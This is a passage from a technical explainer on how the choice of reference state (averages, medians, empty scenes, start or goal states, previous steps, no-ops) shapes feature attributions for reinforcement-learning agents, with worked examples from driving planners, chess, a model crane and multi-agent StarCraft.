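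Averaging can also distort directions and categories. Two vehicles driving in opposite directions have cosines and sines that average to zero, which doesn't correspond to any direction. If the simulator stores headings as angles, 179° and −179° are almost the same direction, but their average is 0°, which is the opposite direction. The 2026 agent also has an entry for its own type, which is ⅓ for a vehicle, ⅔ for a pedestrian and 1 for a cyclist, so the average of a vehicle and a cyclist is a pedestrian. The 2025 agent uses a separate 0-or-1 entry for each type of road point, so averaging two types cannot produce a third, but it can produce a point that is half lane and half road edge.

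Averaging a car's laser scans can produce an observation that looks like a wall around the car. Suppose each laser hits an object 10 m away in a quarter of the recorded states and reaches its 50 m limit in the rest. The average reading is then 40 m in every direction, the same as if the car were in the middle of a round arena.

### The output at the average is not the average output

Even a plausible average observation may not produce average behaviour. For example, a policy might steer away from obstacles that appear equally often on its left and right. Its average steering would be straight ahead, but the average observation would have an obstacle in the middle, which might make the policy brake hard.

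For a smooth output F and an average observation μ, the difference is approximately

average of F(x) − F(μ) ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ · Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of F at μ with respect to entries i and j, and Cov is their covariance, which measures how they vary together. A linear policy has no second derivatives, so the two outputs agree. For a policy that combines its inputs in other ways, they generally differ. The formula is exact for the earlier braking rule, where the difference between 0.375 and 0.25 comes entirely from the covariance of presence and gap.

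The attributions add up to F(x) − F(μ), so a user who reads their sum as the difference from the agent's average output will be wrong by however much F(μ) differs from that average.

### The average state of the Lorenz-63 system

Lorenz-63 is simple enough to work out what happens at the average state, which the August 2026 study *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses as a reference. The system's equations are

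dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z,

and the network predicts the state 0.25 time units ahead.

The equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so over a long run both average about zero. The average state is therefore close to (0, 0, z̄), where z̄ is the average of z. When x and y are both zero, their rates of change are zero too, so a system that started at (0, 0, z̄) would move straight towards the origin, with z shrinking as z̄ · e^(−8t/3), and would never visit either lobe. After 0.25 time units, z would be 0.51 z̄. But the long-run average of z is the same 0.25 time units later, so the average correct forecast is still z̄, about twice the correct forecast for the average state.

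An all-zero reference is no better. In the original units, (0, 0, 0) is a point of balance, where the system would stay if nothing disturbed it. The output there is exactly zero, as the 2017 paper requires, but according to the 2026 study, the point lies away from the states the system visits. After standardising, zero becomes the average state.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that an average state that never occurs may be a problem for a model trained on realistic states, and that such averages are common when there are many variables. For example, with 100 independent standardised features, each feature is often near its average, but all of them almost never are at once, so a typical observation is about √100 = 10 units from the average observation.

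### Medians and most common categories

A median or most common value avoids some of these impossible entries. For agents, the main advantage of a median is that the median of a binary flag is 0 or 1, except in an exact tie. The most common type of road segment is also a real type. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists both the average and the median image among its "uninformative" references.

The combination of medians can still be wrong. Suppose a slot is occupied in 60% of states, with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 100 m, and holds zeros the rest of the time. The median occupancy flag is 1, so the reference contains a car. But the median gap includes the zeros from the empty slots, which lower it from 50 m to about 17 m, so the agent is tailgating in the reference state.

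Categories and numbers can be inconsistent in the same way. If 40% of neighbours are pedestrians, 30% are cyclists and 30% are cars, combining the most common type with the median speed will probably give a pedestrian moving at a cyclist's speed. It is safer to choose the flags and categories first, then take medians only over matching entries, such as the median gap over occupied slots. Another option is to use the recorded observation closest to the median, since that state at least occurred.

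### What the path passes through

The straight line from an all-zero reference to an observation x consists of the points αx, with α rising from 0 to 1, so every entry grows in proportion. Suppose the 2026 agent sees a car 40 m ahead that is 4.8 m long. A quarter of the way along the path, the car is 10 m ahead and 1.2 m long, and the agent's speed and distance to its goal are also a quarter of their real values. The path begins with tiny cars at the agent's position, which then move away and grow to full size. The agent saw no such traffic in training, yet integrated gradients gives the slopes at these points the same weight as those near the real observation.

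Using random noise instead of zeros doesn't solve this. According to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, noise is just as far outside the data and gives explanations that are no more meaningful.

Paths to the observations are shorter from the average observation μ than from any other fixed reference, as measured by average squared distance. For any fixed reference c, the observations' average squared distance from c equals their average squared distance from μ plus the squared distance between c and μ. A shorter path leaves less room for strange inputs.

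But an average observation can be close to the data without being realistic itself. Headings lie on a circle, and the average of evenly spread headings is at its empty centre. Every path from there to a real heading passes through states in which the vehicle's direction is only partly defined. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that points between training examples belong to the training distribution only if it is convex, which is a strong assumption. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* adds that even a path between two realistic states may cross unrealistic ones.

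A network can perform well without having sensible slopes. The Lorenz-63 network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data, yet its slopes and attributions could differ most from those of the true equations where its forecasts were best. For inputs unlike the training data, even the network's outputs are untested.

### When zeros or averages are defensible

Zeros are a reasonable reference if zero has a single meaning in each entry and occurred in the policy's training observations. Highway-env's time-to-collision grid nearly meets these conditions. It contains a 1 in the cell for the second at which a collision would occur and zeros elsewhere, so the agent receives an all-zero grid when no collision is expected.

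Developers can also train a model to treat the zero vector as neutral. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) uses a blank molecule as its reference, with every atom feature set to zero. The network didn't treat it as neutral at first, so the researchers added it to the training data. Each batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 blank ones labelled 1 and 33 blank ones labelled 0. Because the blank molecules' labels were evenly split, the network learned to output 0.5 for them. This training sets the output at the reference but not along the path to the real molecule, which still passes through atoms with fractional features. For an agent, the developers would also have to decide what the policy should do when it observes nothing, and that decision would become part of every explanation.

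An average is defensible when the features are continuous and always present, most observations form a single cluster, and the user wants to know how this case differs from the population. Medical measurements often meet these conditions, as do some of an agent's measurements of its own state, such as its speed on a motorway. A table of neighbours does not, nor does any observation in which the agent takes opposite actions depending on which side an obstacle is on.

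Most agents' observations mix different kinds of entry, so a single rule for the whole vector is hard to justify. For a driving agent, a more careful reference might use the average speed for the agent's own car and leave its width, length and type at their observed values. Those three entries then get no credit, which is appropriate if the question isn't about how the car's size or type affected the decision. Whoever sets the reference also has to choose whether the rows for neighbouring cars should be empty or represent ordinary traffic, and averaging the entries in those rows can't settle that choice.

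## What does an empty scene measure when an agent acts differently in one?

An empty-scene reference is the observation the agent would receive if every other entity were gone. For a driving agent, this is usually the same road without traffic, with the agent's own speed, route and map unchanged. Such a state can occur, unlike most average observations. The attributions then divide up the difference that the traffic makes to the agent's output.

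### Four ways to empty a scene

The simplest way to empty a scene is to delete its objects from a list. PlanT 2.0, a planner for simulated driving, receives a separate block of numbers for each nearby object, along with the road layout, the speed limit and its route. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) use this format in *PlanT 2.0* because it lets them move, add or remove single objects. An empty scene is then a shorter list, with no placeholders for the removed objects.

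But even deletion can have side effects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, found that PlanT 2.0's plans vary when the same objects arrive in a different order. They therefore count a change as real only if the planned speed changes by more than 2.0 m/s or the planned path by more than 1.5 m, which are the 99th percentiles of the variation caused by order alone.

A second method leaves the entities in the input but blocks their influence inside the network. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) does this in models that represent road users as a graph, by cutting the links between a target and its neighbours. Many such models average over the linked neighbours, and an average over no neighbours is 0/0. The software has to supply some value in that case, so this method can still introduce a filler.

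If the user empties a fixed-size table by clearing only the presence flags, the other entries keep their observed values, and a row can describe an absent car 20 m ahead, which the simulator never produces. The user should therefore also set those entries to the simulator's own padding values.

The most thorough option is to remove the vehicles in the simulator and let it compute a new observation. This also updates entries that depend on several objects, such as laser distances, and can bring new objects into view. If a truck was hiding a cyclist, the new observation includes the cyclist, who would still be missing if the truck were only deleted from the list.

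None of these methods removes traffic's earlier effects on the agent's own state. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated PlanT 2.0's car in four scenes with an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming traffic was still there. In the training data, the expert driver pulled out to overtake only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign of a clear road. An emptied scene that keeps this angle still reflects the earlier decision to overtake.

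The user also has to decide what belongs to the scene. PlanT 2.0's object list includes traffic lights and stop signs, so emptying it also removes any red light, which gives the agent permission to go. The list includes pedestrians only while they are moving, so an empty list doesn't rule out someone standing at the kerb.

### Drawing a path from empty to full

There is no natural halfway point between no car and one car. Baseline Shapley doesn't need one because it adds whole cars one at a time. With n cars there are 2ⁿ possible scenes, which is 1,024 for ten cars but over a billion for thirty, so researchers usually sample some of the orders in which the cars can be added.

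Integrated gradients needs intermediate states. One option is to keep each car's observed position and size but scale its influence in the network by a weight α that rises from 0 to 1. This avoids the shrunken cars on the path from an all-zero vector, but it doesn't work with every network. Suppose the network averages its neighbours' contributions eⱼ with weights wⱼ:

average = Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

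If every weight equals α, then α cancels out of the average, which is the same at α = 0.01 as at α = 1. The whole change from empty to full is a jump at α = 0. Integrated gradients does not capture that jump, so completeness fails, as it does for decision trees.

The jump disappears if the average always includes the agent itself. With a weight of 1 for the agent and αs for a single car, the car's share is αs/(1 + αs), which rises smoothly from 0. However, the network still wasn't trained on partially present cars.

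The cars can instead drive in from the limit of the sensing range, so that most intermediate states are ordinary traffic. The user must then account separately for any change in the output when the cars first appear. Each path gives a different attribution, as *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, so the user must choose a path as well as a reference.

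### An empty road is a reason to drive fast

An empty road gives a driving agent a good reason to speed up. Suppose an agent would drive at 30 m/s on an empty road and plans to drive at 6 m/s in traffic. With the empty road as the reference, the attributions add up to −24 m/s and explain what slowed the agent down. They don't explain why the agent would drive at 30 m/s on the empty road, because that decision is part of the reference.

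If the observed road is empty too, the explanation is blank, however hard the agent accelerates.

A user can easily overlook the agent's decision in the reference scene when the output is braking. Let b be braking on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the planned speed be 30(1 − b) m/s. On the empty road, braking is 0 and speed is 30 m/s. The scene therefore meets the 2017 requirement of a near-zero output if the user explains braking, but fails it if the user explains speed. Both numbers describe the same decision, and the speed attributions are the braking attributions multiplied by −30. The zero comes from how the user expresses the decision, and it doesn't make the road neutral.

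A standard formula for following traffic shows what the empty scene leaves out. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, PlanT 2.0 learned from an expert program that uses the Intelligent Driver Model. In its usual form, this model sets the acceleration, as a fraction of the maximum, to

1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²,

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it should keep. If the car is at half its desired speed and s* is 1.1 times the actual gap, the result is 1 − 0.0625 − 1.21 = −0.2725, which is gentle braking. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the result is 0.9375, which is nearly full acceleration. The car ahead therefore gets −1.21, over four times the braking that the user set out to explain.

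That figure is correct, since the car ahead has to cancel the free-road acceleration before it can cause any braking. But a user who also wants to explain the acceleration of 0.9375 needs another reference. An empty road on which the car already travels at its desired speed would give an output of zero, and the acceleration would then be attributed to the car's low speed.

Anything that stays the same when the scene is emptied is left out of the explanation. If the agent slows down for a bend or a low speed limit, it will do so on the empty road too, so neither will appear as a reason. An empty-scene reference is good for finding out how other road users affected a decision, but not for explaining the decision as a whole.

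### When either car would be enough

Even the effect of other road users can have more than one correct description. Suppose that one car has stopped ahead and another is about to cross the agent's path. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 if the respective car is present and 0 if it is not, and let the agent brake according to

b = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

The agent brakes fully if one or both cars are present. Starting from the empty scene, adding the first car raises braking from 0 to 1, and adding the second changes nothing. Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders and gives each car 0.5. Integrated gradients also gives each car 0.5, because the slope for each car at the point (α, α) is 1 − α, which averages 0.5 along the path. But removing either car alone from the full scene has zero effect, because the agent still brakes at 1.

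By contrast, the rule b = a₁a₂ makes both cars necessary. It would suit a two-lane road with a slow car in each lane, where the agent could overtake if either lane were free.

| | Either car is enough | Both cars are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding one car to the empty scene | +1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing one car from the full scene | 0 | −1 |
| Each car's attribution from the empty scene | 0.5 | 0.5 |

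The attributions are identical, although the policies react in opposite ways to a single removal. An attribution from the empty scene measures how much each car contributes to the agent braking here rather than on an empty road. A removal tests whether the agent would still brake if only that car were gone. It is wrong under both rules to read 0.5 as meaning that removing one car would halve the braking. Two removal effects of zero don't show that neither car matters, because that would imply the agent is braking for no reason.

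Removing one car at a time uses a different reference for each car, the observed scene without that car, so the effects don't have to add up to any particular total. They sum to 0 under the first rule and −2 under the second, while braking differs by 1 between the empty and full scenes.

### What single removals show about driving decisions

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez describe a scene that fits the case in which both cars are necessary. Two slower cars block both lanes, so the agent has to slow down, and removing either car changes its plan substantially. Across more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured the change in PlanT 2.0's planned speed and path. Their method explains the decision itself and does not use Shapley values.

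They tested attention weights, which describe how strongly a network draws on each object. Many researchers use these weights as a measure of importance. On straight single-lane roads, the best-scoring attention method found 98.3% of the objects whose removal mattered, but in scenes with two such objects, it found only about 48%. At its most selective setting on the single-lane roads, only 27.9% of the objects it picked out on their own passed the removal test.

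The last figure may make attention look slightly worse than it is. In a queue of slow cars, removing the nearest one leaves the next one ahead, and the planned speed may change by less than the 2.0 m/s threshold. The nearest car would then count as irrelevant under the removal test because another car would have had much the same effect. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest instead that attention favours the car directly ahead even when its relative speed gives the agent no reason to react. Removing pairs of cars would help distinguish these explanations.

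In *Importance is in your attention*, Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) removed road users one at a time and also all at once. They used 2,000 recorded scenes and a model that forecasts the self-driving car's path, which they treated as a stand-in for its plan. Most removals hardly changed the direction of the path. The median change was 0.002 radians (about 0.1 degrees) and the largest was 0.283 radians (16 degrees), but some forecasts moved by as much as 20 m. Attention on the most-attended road user had a correlation of 0.48 with the effect of removing it. When the researchers emptied the scene, the correlation between the summed attention on all road users and the change in the path was only 0.20, so the sum was a poor guide to the effect of the traffic as a whole.

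Removing parts of an object can reveal what a policy responds to. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones behind a roadworks sign but left the sign in the lane, PlanT 2.0 planned a path straight through the sign. But it still swerved when they moved the entire roadworks to the opposite lane. A user who treated the roadworks as a single object would correctly find that it caused the swerve, but would miss that the planner was reacting to the cones, largely regardless of where they stood.

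With camera images, removal also requires software to paint a plausible background over the object. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, did this for 210 street scenes and measured how the path planned by the driving model Alpamayo 1 changed. They ranked objects by how much removing them changed the path. Over three runs with different random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and 39.7% of the top three stayed in the top three. They suggest that the model combines overlapping cues, such as a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights that all mean "stop". If so, this is like the case where either car would be enough, and removing one object has a small effect that is easily lost in random variation.

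### When the output is accuracy

Much of the evidence on removing road users is about forecasting models, which predict where a car or pedestrian will go. It explains the forecast's accuracy, which is a different output from an agent's decision. A nearby road user can change a forecast a lot without making it more accurate, and accuracy can only be measured once the true path is known.

Panda and colleagues measured how removing an object changed both Alpamayo 1's planned path and its accuracy. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took. Among the quarter of objects with the largest effect on the planned path, the size of this effect had almost no correlation (0.03) with the change in accuracy. An object's effect on accuracy therefore cannot be used to measure its effect on the decision.

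Makansi and colleagues applied Baseline Shapley to forecast accuracy. Their reference for the target's past movement was a stationary person or vehicle, and their reference for neighbours was the scene without them. They summarised each scene by the neighbour that helped the forecast most. As a check, they inserted a random agent from another scene or time, which should contribute nothing.

On three common benchmarks of pedestrians and street traffic, the most helpful real neighbour contributed almost nothing, nearly the same as the dummy. The target's own past accounted for nearly all the accuracy. On recordings of professional basketball, real players contributed clearly more than dummies. The method can therefore detect interaction where a model uses it, which makes the near-zero results on the other data more convincing. Replacing neighbours with random players from other games instead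 of removing them led to the same conclusions.

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis with newer models and reached a different conclusion. They also used Shapley values for accuracy, and separated the neighbours that improved a forecast from those that made it worse. The table gives the average distance between the true path and the best of several forecasts. The length and number of forecasts vary between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

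| Model and data | All neighbours | No neighbours | Only helpful neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, street traffic (Makansi and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Trajectron++, basketball (Makansi and colleagues) | 4.86 | 6.62 | not tested |
| QEANet, street traffic (Jost and colleagues) | 1.203 | 1.317 | 1.106 |
| MTR, street traffic (Jost and colleagues) | 0.700 | 0.893 | 0.695 |

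Including all the neighbours reduced QEANet's error by 0.114, while including only the helpful ones reduced it by 0.211. The harmful neighbours cancelled almost half of the benefit for QEANet but hardly any for MTR. Some of the gain in the last column is inevitable, because Jost and colleagues chose the helpful neighbours by looking at the true path. Even if neighbours only added random noise to the forecasts, keeping the ones that happened to help would lower the error.

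More worryingly, an attribution may be right for one trained network and wrong for another with the same design, data and accuracy. When Jost and colleagues ran one trained QEANet model with five random seeds, it was mostly consistent about which neighbours helped. But when they trained the model five times, the five versions agreed little more than chance would predict. A developer who retrains a policy should therefore compute its explanations again.

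Human judgements of relevance don't settle the question either. *CausalAgents* (2022) had people label which road users could have influenced a vehicle, then removed the others. This usually changed the forecast error by 0.1 m or less, but sometimes by as much as 8 m, and many forecasts improved. Jost and colleagues found that road users labelled as relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's accuracy.

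Researchers have also used integrated gradients to explain accuracy, but with a reference that only looks like an empty scene. In *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) studied VectorNet, a model that receives roads and movements as lists of short line segments. The output they explained was the negative squared error of the forecast. For the reference, they set types and identity numbers to zero and added random noise to positions and speeds, because they wanted it to produce the worst possible forecast.

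Lu and colleagues tested two versions of the model at an American intersection. For the version trained on a Chinese motorway, 68% of the attribution went to the target's own path, 28% to other road users and 4% to the map. For the version trained on an American roundabout, the shares were 58%, 26% and 16%. Lu and colleagues link the motorway-trained version's poor performance to how little it used the map, which is plausible but rests on a comparison of two models.

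Other road users' share of over a quarter doesn't contradict the near-zero contributions that Makansi and colleagues found. Scrambling a neighbour's position can mislead a model in a way that removing the neighbour cannot, so part of that share may be error caused by the noise. The models and datasets also differ.

### Removing a chess piece

Chess has an empty scene that is neutral for at least one output. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, explains a chess program's estimate of White's chance of winning, using a board with only the two kings as the reference. The rules of chess guarantee that this position is a draw, which he scores as 0.5. No rule of driving makes an empty road neutral between braking and accelerating.

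One of Spinnato's examples has two white rooks against a black queen, with equal chances for both sides. Each rook gets an attribution of +0.28 and the queen gets −0.56. Removing only the queen raises White's chance from 50% to 99.7%, a change of 0.497 rather than 0.56. With the queen gone, one rook gives White a chance of about 98%, so the second adds less than 2 percentage points. The rooks are then like the two cars, either of which would have made the agent brake. Spinnato warns that a piece's attribution is not the effect of removing it.

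Removing pieces can also produce an illegal position, such as one in which the player to move could capture the enemy king. Spinnato's program then gives the move to the other player, and if the position is still illegal, it scores the position as a draw. Both repairs affect the attributions, because having the move can decide a game and the draw is a filler value that no chess program has calculated. The kings always stay on the board, so they never get credit, even in a game Spinnato cites in which the best move was a quiet king move.

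Explaining the choice of a move is harder, because the available moves depend on the pieces. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called SARFA, which removes one piece at a time, never a king, and compares only moves that are legal both before and after the removal. SARFA doesn't use Shapley values, and it explains the decision, not its accuracy.

SARFA starts from the Q-value of each move. Removing White's queen usually makes all of White's moves much worse, so a simple difference in Q-values would mark the queen as important even if it had no part in the chosen move. SARFA therefore converts the Q-values into shares with the softmax function:

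P(move) = exp(Q(move)) / Σ exp(Q(every move)).

If removing a piece lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares don't change, and the piece gets no credit. Let Δp be the drop in the chosen move's share, and D a measure of how much the removal reshuffles the other moves. With K = 1/(1 + D), the piece's score is

2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is high only if the removal hurts the chosen move and leaves the others' relative merits mostly alone.

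This correction deals with part of the problem of the empty road by discounting the general effect of being in a better or worse position and keeping what is specific to the decision. It also seems to help people. Puri and colleagues gave puzzles to forty chess players, who solved 72% with SARFA's highlights, 57% with no highlights, and only 41% and 25% with highlights from two earlier methods that lack the correction. But a highlight can help someone solve a puzzle without showing how the program chose its move.

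Removing a piece also empties its square, which may open a line for other pieces. In another of Spinnato's positions, a white pawn gets a negative score for White because it blocks a checkmate by White. The score combines the effect of losing the pawn with the effect of opening the line, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA cannot show the importance of squares that are already empty, although an open file is often the reason for a rook move. They propose adding pieces to such squares in future work. The user would have to choose which piece to add, and a pawn and a queen on the same square could produce very different results.

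## Can a start state, a goal state or a no-op serve as the reference?

An agent that acts over time passes through real states, so a user can choose one as the reference instead of inventing a state or averaging several. The user can choose the first state of the episode, the goal, the previous step or the final state. For a machine that runs continuously, the normal operating point is also available. Another option is to compare the agent's action with doing nothing, which programmers call a no-op. These references are all easy to name, but they can give contradictory explanations of the same decision.

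### A crane with three references

Wang, Mase and Egi (2020), in *Attribution-based Salience Method towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, explained the decisions of an agent that controls a model crane. The crane's trolley runs along a horizontal rail, and the load hanging from it by a wire swings when the trolley moves. The agent has to deliver the load quickly and with almost no swing at the goal. At each step, it either accelerates towards a top speed of 0.73 m/s or brakes towards a standstill. It observes the trolley's distance and velocity, and the wire's angle and angular velocity.

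The controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action. To explain the chosen action rather than the Q-values, Wang and colleagues added a final layer that selects the action with the higher Q-value. Gradient methods don't work with such an output, so they used KernelSHAP, which needs only the model's outputs. They calculated the attributions throughout a delivery, using the start, middle and goal positions as references.

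With the start position as the reference, velocity mattered most at first, then the wire angle while the trolley was moving fast, then distance near the goal. With the goal position, distance and velocity swapped places, so distance mattered most at first and velocity mattered most near the goal. Their attributions were similar in size but opposite in sign. With the middle position, distance mattered a lot for the first five seconds. Other variables overtook it at around eight seconds, but it mattered most at the end.

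Part of this reversal is arithmetic, because a variable close to its reference value gets little credit. Shortly after the start, the trolley has gained much of its top speed but has hardly moved, so velocity differs from its starting value far more than distance does. Shortly before the goal, the trolley has almost no distance left but is still moving. Velocity can therefore get more credit than distance near the start when the start state is the reference, and near the goal when the goal state is the reference, even if the agent relies on both variables in the same way throughout.

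The choice of reference can also change the sign of an attribution. Suppose a trolley starts 6 m from its goal and follows a rule that ignores the swing. It accelerates (output 1) if the remaining distance in metres is more than twice its speed in metres per second, and otherwise it brakes (output 0). The table gives the Baseline Shapley attributions, with distance first and velocity second.

| State to explain | Action | Start (6 m, 0 m/s) | Middle (3 m, 0.73 m/s) | Goal (0 m, 0 m/s) |
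|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 m left, 0.37 m/s | Accelerate | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 m left, 0.73 m/s | Brake | −½ and −½ | −1 and 0 | ½ and −½ |

The rule accelerates in the start state and brakes in the goal state, so only braking needs an explanation with the start reference, and only accelerating with the goal reference. The last metre counts as a reason to brake when compared with 6 m, and as a reason to accelerate when compared with no distance. The equal and opposite values in the last column resemble what Wang and colleagues found with the goal reference. The rule doesn't reproduce all their curves, but it shows that one fixed policy can look like several strategies.

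### The explanation that operators recognise

Wang and colleagues preferred the start position because its results made sense for the three phases in which human operators work (accelerating, holding top speed and braking).

But Wang and colleagues also write that the strategy they found with this reference differs from the usual human one. An operator first watches distance and velocity to stop near the goal as fast as possible, and only then steadies the load with small movements timed to the wire angle. The agent seems to deal with the swing on the way, and they say this is why it delivers faster. The preferred explanation therefore matches the operators' phases but not what they watch.

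Operators will probably understand an explanation they agree with, but their agreement is weak evidence that it describes the controller. If an agent had learned a strange or dangerous strategy, choosing the reference by intuition would tend to hide it. The finding about the swing would be more convincing if the researchers had changed the wire angle at high speed and checked whether the agent's action changed.

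For more complicated tasks, Wang and colleagues suggest a different reference for each phase. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) similarly explains the actions of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, separately for each phase of its movement. While the robot is in the air, it relies mainly on its height above the ground to prepare to land. In another phase, its body tilts backwards and it appears to adjust its front leg to the tilt.

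Using a separate reference for each phase of the stride would help explain why the robot moves a leg this way rather than the way it usually does at that point. But the reference would change at every boundary between phases, so an attribution may jump there even if neither the policy nor the robot's movement has changed abruptly.

### Normal operation as a reference

A factory machine may have no start or goal, only a condition that its controller should maintain. Let x₀ be the observation in that condition and u₀ the command that maintains it. If the policy is roughly linear nearby, its command is

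u = u₀ + Σᵢ kᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ),

and integrated gradients from x₀ gives each entry kᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ). This is exactly the correction that the controller makes for that entry's deviation, which an engineer can check against the design. The explanation leaves out u₀, the effort of keeping the machine steady.

A task can have a target value that isn't used as the reference when explaining the agent's decisions. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), Bezold, Wagner and colleagues trained an agent to run the air compressors of a tool factory. The agent loses reward for exceeding a desired pressure, but their SHAP explanations used 1,024 randomly sampled states as the reference. In the version with one compressor, they report a SHAP value of 0.374 for pressure, on a scale where 1 is the highest command. That value is relative to the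 random states. If the desired pressure were the reference, pressure would get a value of zero whenever the plant was running exactly at that pressure.

The desired pressure alone would not have defined an operating point, because the agent also observes the forecast demand and the current load of every compressor, and three compressors can share the same demand in many ways. Anyone who wants a normal state as the reference has to choose one of these combinations of loads or average over several.

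Even a standing pose, which seems an obvious neutral state for a legged robot, would need care as a reference. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) applied gradients and integrated gradients to a walking robot's policy and found that joint positions gained influence as the terrain became harder. If the reference were a standing pose, some of this increase would be automatic, because a robot on stairs bends its joints further from that pose. The study also has evidence that doesn't depend on a reference. A policy that received joint positions climbed 10.0 stairs on average before failing, compared with 6.5 for a policy that received only a simplified description of the robot's balance.

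*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) takes its reference from other robots rather than from a neutral pose. Its robots imitate recorded movements, which two networks, called encoders, summarise for the policy. To measure what an encoder contributes, the researchers swapped its output among 1,000 robots simulated in parallel. On a humanoid robot, swapping one encoder's output left the joint error at 0.204 radians, while swapping the other's raised it to 0.223, as much as losing both. The swapped outputs are realistic but describe another robot's movement, so they give the policy wrong information, which may harm it more than having none.

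### The previous step

A start state becomes less relevant as an episode goes on. The same problem arises in research on side effects, which aims to stop agents from changing their surroundings unnecessarily. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for such agents, notes that comparing with the starting state needs no computation but counts every natural change as a side effect. Similarly, an attribution that uses the start state as its reference can give credit to anything that has changed since then, including the weather or the time of day, if the policy responds to it.

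The previous step is a more recent reference than the start state. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses this idea for financial forecasts. It takes the inputs of an earlier run as the reference for a later one, so the attributions add up to how much the forecast changed. For an agent, they would add up to the change in its output since the previous step.

In the earlier braking example, suppose the gap to the car ahead shrinks from 22 m to 20 m. Braking rises from 0.78 to 0.80, and all of the 0.02 increase is attributed to the gap. This correctly explains why the agent brakes slightly harder than a moment ago, but not why it was already braking at 0.78. If nothing changes between the two observations, every attribution is zero, even at full braking. If the car has just cut in, its row in the previous observation is empty, so the attributions again depend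 on the filler values.

Adding up these small attributions over many steps explains the whole change since the start. The path then follows the states the agent actually passed through, not a straight line.

### Following the episode to its end

*Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* also uses the agent's real trajectory as the path, but follows it forwards to the end of the episode. The method trains teams of agents in StarCraft battles. A critic network estimates the team's Q-value from all the agents' observations and actions. Integrated gradients divides this value among the agents, and each agent's share becomes its training target.

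An earlier method, *RUDDER* (2018), had used integrated gradients to divide a predicted total reward. The Q-value paper objects that *RUDDER* drew a straight line to a zero vector, which ignores how states and actions really change. Its own path consists of short straight lines between consecutive steps. If xₖ stands for all observations and actions at step k, and T is the last step, then

Q(xₜ) − Q(x_T) = [Q(xₜ) − Q(xₜ₊₁)] + … + [Q(x_T₋₁) − Q(x_T)].

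Integrated gradients divides each bracket among the entries, using the later step as the reference for the earlier one. In tests, five points on each short line worked about as well as 10 or 25, but fewer than five made training unstable.

The final reference is the state in which the battle ends, with no further action. The paper sets its Q-value to zero, so the agents' shares add up to the full Q(xₜ). Unlike a steering command of zero, this zero is justified, because no reward can be earned after the battle ends.

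However, the justification applies to true Q-values, and the method divides the output of a trained critic. If the critic outputs 3 for the final state, the shares add up to 3 less than the Q-value they are meant to divide. The justification also requires the episode to be over, but the published algorithm can stop at a time limit, when surviving units might still have rewards to earn. Finally, the final state is not free of signal, since it shows which units survived.

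Using the later part of the episode is a more serious problem for explanations. Suppose two battles are identical up to some step and then diverge by chance. The critic gives the team the same Q-value at that step in both, but the agents' shares can differ because the later steps differ. This may be acceptable in training, which uses complete recordings, but it makes the explanation of a decision depend on events that the agent could not have known about.

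A real path can even give credit to an entry that has the same value at both ends. Take the output x · y, with a reference of (0, 0) and an observation of (1, 0). The straight line between them gives both entries a credit of 0. A path that runs from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0) gives x a credit of 1 and y a credit of −1, because the output rises by 1 as x increases and falls by 1 as y returns to 0. Both paths have the same endpoints and satisfy completeness.

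We can learn little about the method's reference from its success in battle. In its own tests on a map where each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots, it reached a median win rate of 85%, against 16% for a rival method, QMIX. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on the same map and reported medians of 79% and 80%. Neither paper replaced the reference and the path while keeping the rest of the method the same.

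### A teammate who does nothing

Li and colleagues change actions instead of states. They measure an agent's contribution by how much the critic's output changes when a default action replaces the agent's real one. They average this change over different groups of teammates with the Shapley formula. The default is a zero vector, which they chose "for convenience".

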